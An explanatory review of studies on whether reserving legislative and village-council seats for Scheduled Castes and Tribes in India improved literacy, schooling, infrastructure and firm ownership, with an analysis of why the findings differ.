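Legislators in India spend most of their time in their constituencies, helping people get things from the state. If Scheduled Caste legislators did more for their own group, that group should fare better in reserved constituencies. Jensenius (2015), in *Development from Representation?*, looked for this effect using data from 1971 and 2001 on more than 3,100 constituencies in 15 states.

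Officials reserve constituencies where many Scheduled Caste people live, and these may already be poorer. Jensenius therefore paired each reserved constituency with an unreserved one that had been similar in 1971. She found that after 30 years the two groups did not detectably differ in literacy, employment or village facilities. Scheduled Caste residents hadn't gained relative to their neighbours either.

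These results are much more precise than the estimates for whole states. *From quotas to classrooms* (Owens, Upward and Vinod, 2026) lists Jensenius's figures and reproduces them almost exactly. The gap in literacy between Scheduled Castes and other people was 0.03 percentage points smaller in reserved constituencies, and the data rule out a difference of more than about half a point. The true effect on the share of villages with electricity could be anything from a decrease of three points to an increase of half a point.

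Jensenius also drew on more than 100 interviews with politicians, civil servants, activists and voters. She concludes that some Scheduled Caste politicians would have liked to do more for their group, but they depended on their party to renominate them and on other castes for votes. Her explanation rests partly on what politicians said about their own motives, and they might rather blame their party than admit to other priorities.

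In her Ideas for India article, she writes that the quotas brought thousands of people into positions they had been shut out of, improved voters' opinion of Scheduled Caste politicians, and seem to have reduced discrimination. Reserved constituencies also developed as fast as the others, which is evidence against the fear that inexperienced politicians would do harm.

### Caste and party in village councils

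State governments also reserve village council headships for the two groups. Esther Duflo explains in *Why Political Reservations* that officials allocated these headships at random, as they did the ones reserved for women. Chin and Prakash summarise several studies that found benefits. Besley and colleagues (2004) found that in three southern states, households from the two groups were more likely to get a toilet, an electricity connection or a private water line from the government if the council head came from one of those groups. Duflo, Fischer and Chattopadhyay (2008) found that Scheduled Caste heads provided more facilities in the hamlets where Scheduled Castes were concentrated.

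In West Bengal, Bardhan, Mookherjee and Parra Torrado (2010) found that villages with a head from a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe received more benefits overall, especially for housing and toilets. Within the villages, employment programme benefits shifted towards households from the two groups and away from landless households of other castes, so other poor people lost some of what these households gained.

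Thad Dunning and Janhavi Nilekani found less encouraging results in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. In *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (2013), they report that reserving the council presidency for a marginalised caste or tribe had only weak effects on who received benefits. They attribute this to party loyalty. Indian parties contain people from many castes, so a president who wants to keep her party's support has reason to reward its followers, whatever their caste. Surveys of voters and officials gave some support to this explanation, as did experiments comparing how much party and caste influenced people's votes and whom they expected to benefit.

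Party loyalty can weaken a quota even if the president shares her group's values and has real power, because her party can do more for her career than her group can. This effect will vary from place to place, since rewarding a party's followers is much the same as rewarding a caste where the party draws most of its support from that caste.

### Schools, firms and roads after 2008

Owens and colleagues followed constituencies for ten years longer than Jensenius had, a period in which state legislators gained their own funds for local projects such as roads, street lights and toilets. They also used a stricter comparison, between constituencies just above and just below the cut-off for reservation, which should be much alike except for the reservation. In Ferozpur district in Punjab, for example, about 23 per cent of people belonged to Scheduled Castes, so the district had to reserve two of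 its nine constituencies. These were the two with the highest Scheduled Caste shares, 25.7 and 22.9 per cent. The next had 21.5 per cent and stayed open to everyone.

In 2001 and 2011, reserved constituencies didn't differ significantly from unreserved ones in literacy, employment, village electricity or paved roads. In the 2011 data, rural poverty was 0.1 percentage points lower in reserved constituencies, give or take about one point.

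Owens and colleagues cite two studies of close elections that suggest a single legislator can make a substantial difference to a constituency. Prakash, Rockmore and Uppal (2019) estimate that constituencies that narrowly elected someone facing criminal charges grew about 2.4 percentage points a year more slowly than those that narrowly rejected one. Baskaran and colleagues (2024) found faster growth where a woman had narrowly won. If individual legislators can affect growth that much, Scheduled Caste legislators probably had some power but used it much as other legislators did.

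In 2008 a national commission redrew the constituencies and changed which ones were reserved. Two years later the Right to Education Act made primary schooling compulsory and required private schools to give a quarter of their places to disadvantaged children. Many states enforced it poorly, so local politicians could make a difference. Owens and colleagues compared schooling in constituencies on either side of the new cut-offs for reservation. They also checked for differences in 2005, before the new reservations could have had any effect.

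| Reserved minus unreserved constituencies, in percentage points | 2005 | 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in primary school | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Children in private primary schools | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Scheduled Caste children in private primary schools | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Private schools as a share of all schools | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The gaps for 2010–2017 are all statistically significant, and those for 2005 are not. Owens and colleagues take this as evidence that the reservations improved schooling. But the gap in overall enrolment already existed in 2005, so reservation probably didn't cause it. The evidence is strongest for Scheduled Caste children in private schools, where the gap grew by about 1.4 points. That is a modest but real improvement, since only about 14 per cent of these children attended private schools.

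The legislators' caste may not have been responsible for the gains. Parties often nominated women for the newly reserved seats, so reservation roughly doubled the share of women among legislators, and studies have linked women legislators to better schooling. Owens and colleagues argue that caste mattered, because Scheduled Caste children gained and tribal children did not. But the estimate for tribal children is so imprecise that they could have gained just as much.

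Ahmed used the same boundary change but followed individual villages, about a tenth of which moved from an open constituency into one reserved for Scheduled Castes. He compared changes in these villages with changes in villages that stayed in open constituencies. He also compared villages that left a reserved constituency with those that remained in one.

| Change relative to villages whose status stayed the same | Villages entering reservation | Villages leaving it |
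|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Caste share of pupils | +1.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Firms owned by Scheduled Caste people | +1.1 per village | −1.1 per village |
| Chance of having received a new road | +3.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Chance of having received electricity | +5.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Brightness at night, a rough measure of economic activity | +4% | +2% |

For villages entering reservation, all the changes are at least weakly statistically significant. Pupils gained most, in relative terms, in villages with few Scheduled Caste residents. Ahmed suggests that Scheduled Caste people in these villages face more discrimination and so benefit more from having someone in authority who supports them. The new firms included restaurants and bars, which is striking because many higher-caste Indians used to refuse food that Dalits had touched. Fewer Scheduled Caste firms relied on moneylenders,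 and more borrowed from banks.

The evidence is stronger for schools than for infrastructure. When Ahmed allowed for states already developing at different speeds, the effect on pupils fell to 0.7 points but remained clear. The same adjustment removed much of the effect on roads, electricity and night-time light. He argues that it removes real effects as well as false ones, because these improvements arrive gradually. That is possible, but readers cannot tell how much of the gain was due to reservation.

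Ahmed also concludes that the gains last, because villages that left reservation didn't lose them. This is convincing for pupils, where the data rule out a loss as large as the gain. For firms, the estimated loss is as large as the gain, though it is only weakly significant and shrinks after adjusting for state trends. The measures of roads and electricity can't show a loss, because once a village has a road, Ahmed's data count it as having one in every later year. In these data, leaving reservation could only slow the arrival of new roads.

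The villages that left reserved constituencies in 2008 might also have lost nothing because reservation had never benefited them. Most had been in reserved constituencies since the 1970s, and neither Jensenius nor Owens and colleagues found that such places had pulled ahead. The representation itself is also unlikely to last because, as Ahmed notes, a Scheduled Caste candidate has almost no chance of winning a seat once it stops being reserved.

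As with the schooling results, something other than caste could explain the gains. Legislators elected in newly reserved constituencies were on average 2.4 years younger than those who would otherwise have been elected. They were also less wealthy and faced about one fewer criminal charge each. If legislators facing charges hold back growth, replacing them with politicians who faced fewer could help a village even if the newcomers cared no more about Scheduled Castes than anyone else. An annotator quota can mislead developers in the same way. If a developer recruits deaf people through a university, its labels may change because the new annotators are younger and better educated, and the developer may mistake the difference for deaf people's values.

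### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between Pande's finding on job quotas and Jensenius's finding of no local effect arises because the first concerns state policy and the second compares constituencies. If Scheduled Caste legislators persuade a state government to reserve more jobs, Scheduled Caste people can apply for them wherever they live. Reserved and unreserved constituencies then gain equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal the benefit. Both findings can therefore be right. Reserved seats can give a group influence over state policy even if individual legislators do little for their own constituents.

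Results also vary by outcome, and the strongest positive ones for Scheduled Castes concern things that politicians can influence fairly directly, such as reserved jobs, toilets and school places. A state can raise a job quota with one decision, whereas literacy depends on thousands of schools and families. Government jobs are also too few for a slightly larger quota to have much effect on poverty across a state.

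Differences between Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes explain another part of the disagreement. Jensenius, Owens and colleagues, and Ahmed all studied seats for Scheduled Castes. Chin and Prakash, like Jensenius, found that those seats had no significant effect on poverty. The large effects on poverty and welfare spending come from seats for Scheduled Tribes, and no comparable study of individual constituencies has tested them.

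The period studied may explain why Ahmed and Owens and colleagues found gains for Scheduled Castes that Jensenius did not. National programmes to build rural roads, connect villages to electricity and widen access to schools began or expanded after 2000. A legislator could do little for Scheduled Caste children in 1985, but by 2012 could press a private school to obey the law. If so, reservation helped most when the national government had already set a goal and someone local had to make sure it was met.

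Method could explain the difference just as well. Jensenius compared constituencies after decades of reservation, as did Owens and colleagues, while Ahmed measured changes within a few years of a switch in reservation status. A new legislator may bring a village a road sooner without making it more likely to have one eventually. Ahmed would count that as a gain, but a census some years later would show no difference. The two studies that found better schooling after 2008 also aren't independent, because they used the same national database of schools and the same boundary changes. A fairer test would apply Ahmed's method to the boundary changes of the 1970s, or follow his villages for another twenty years.
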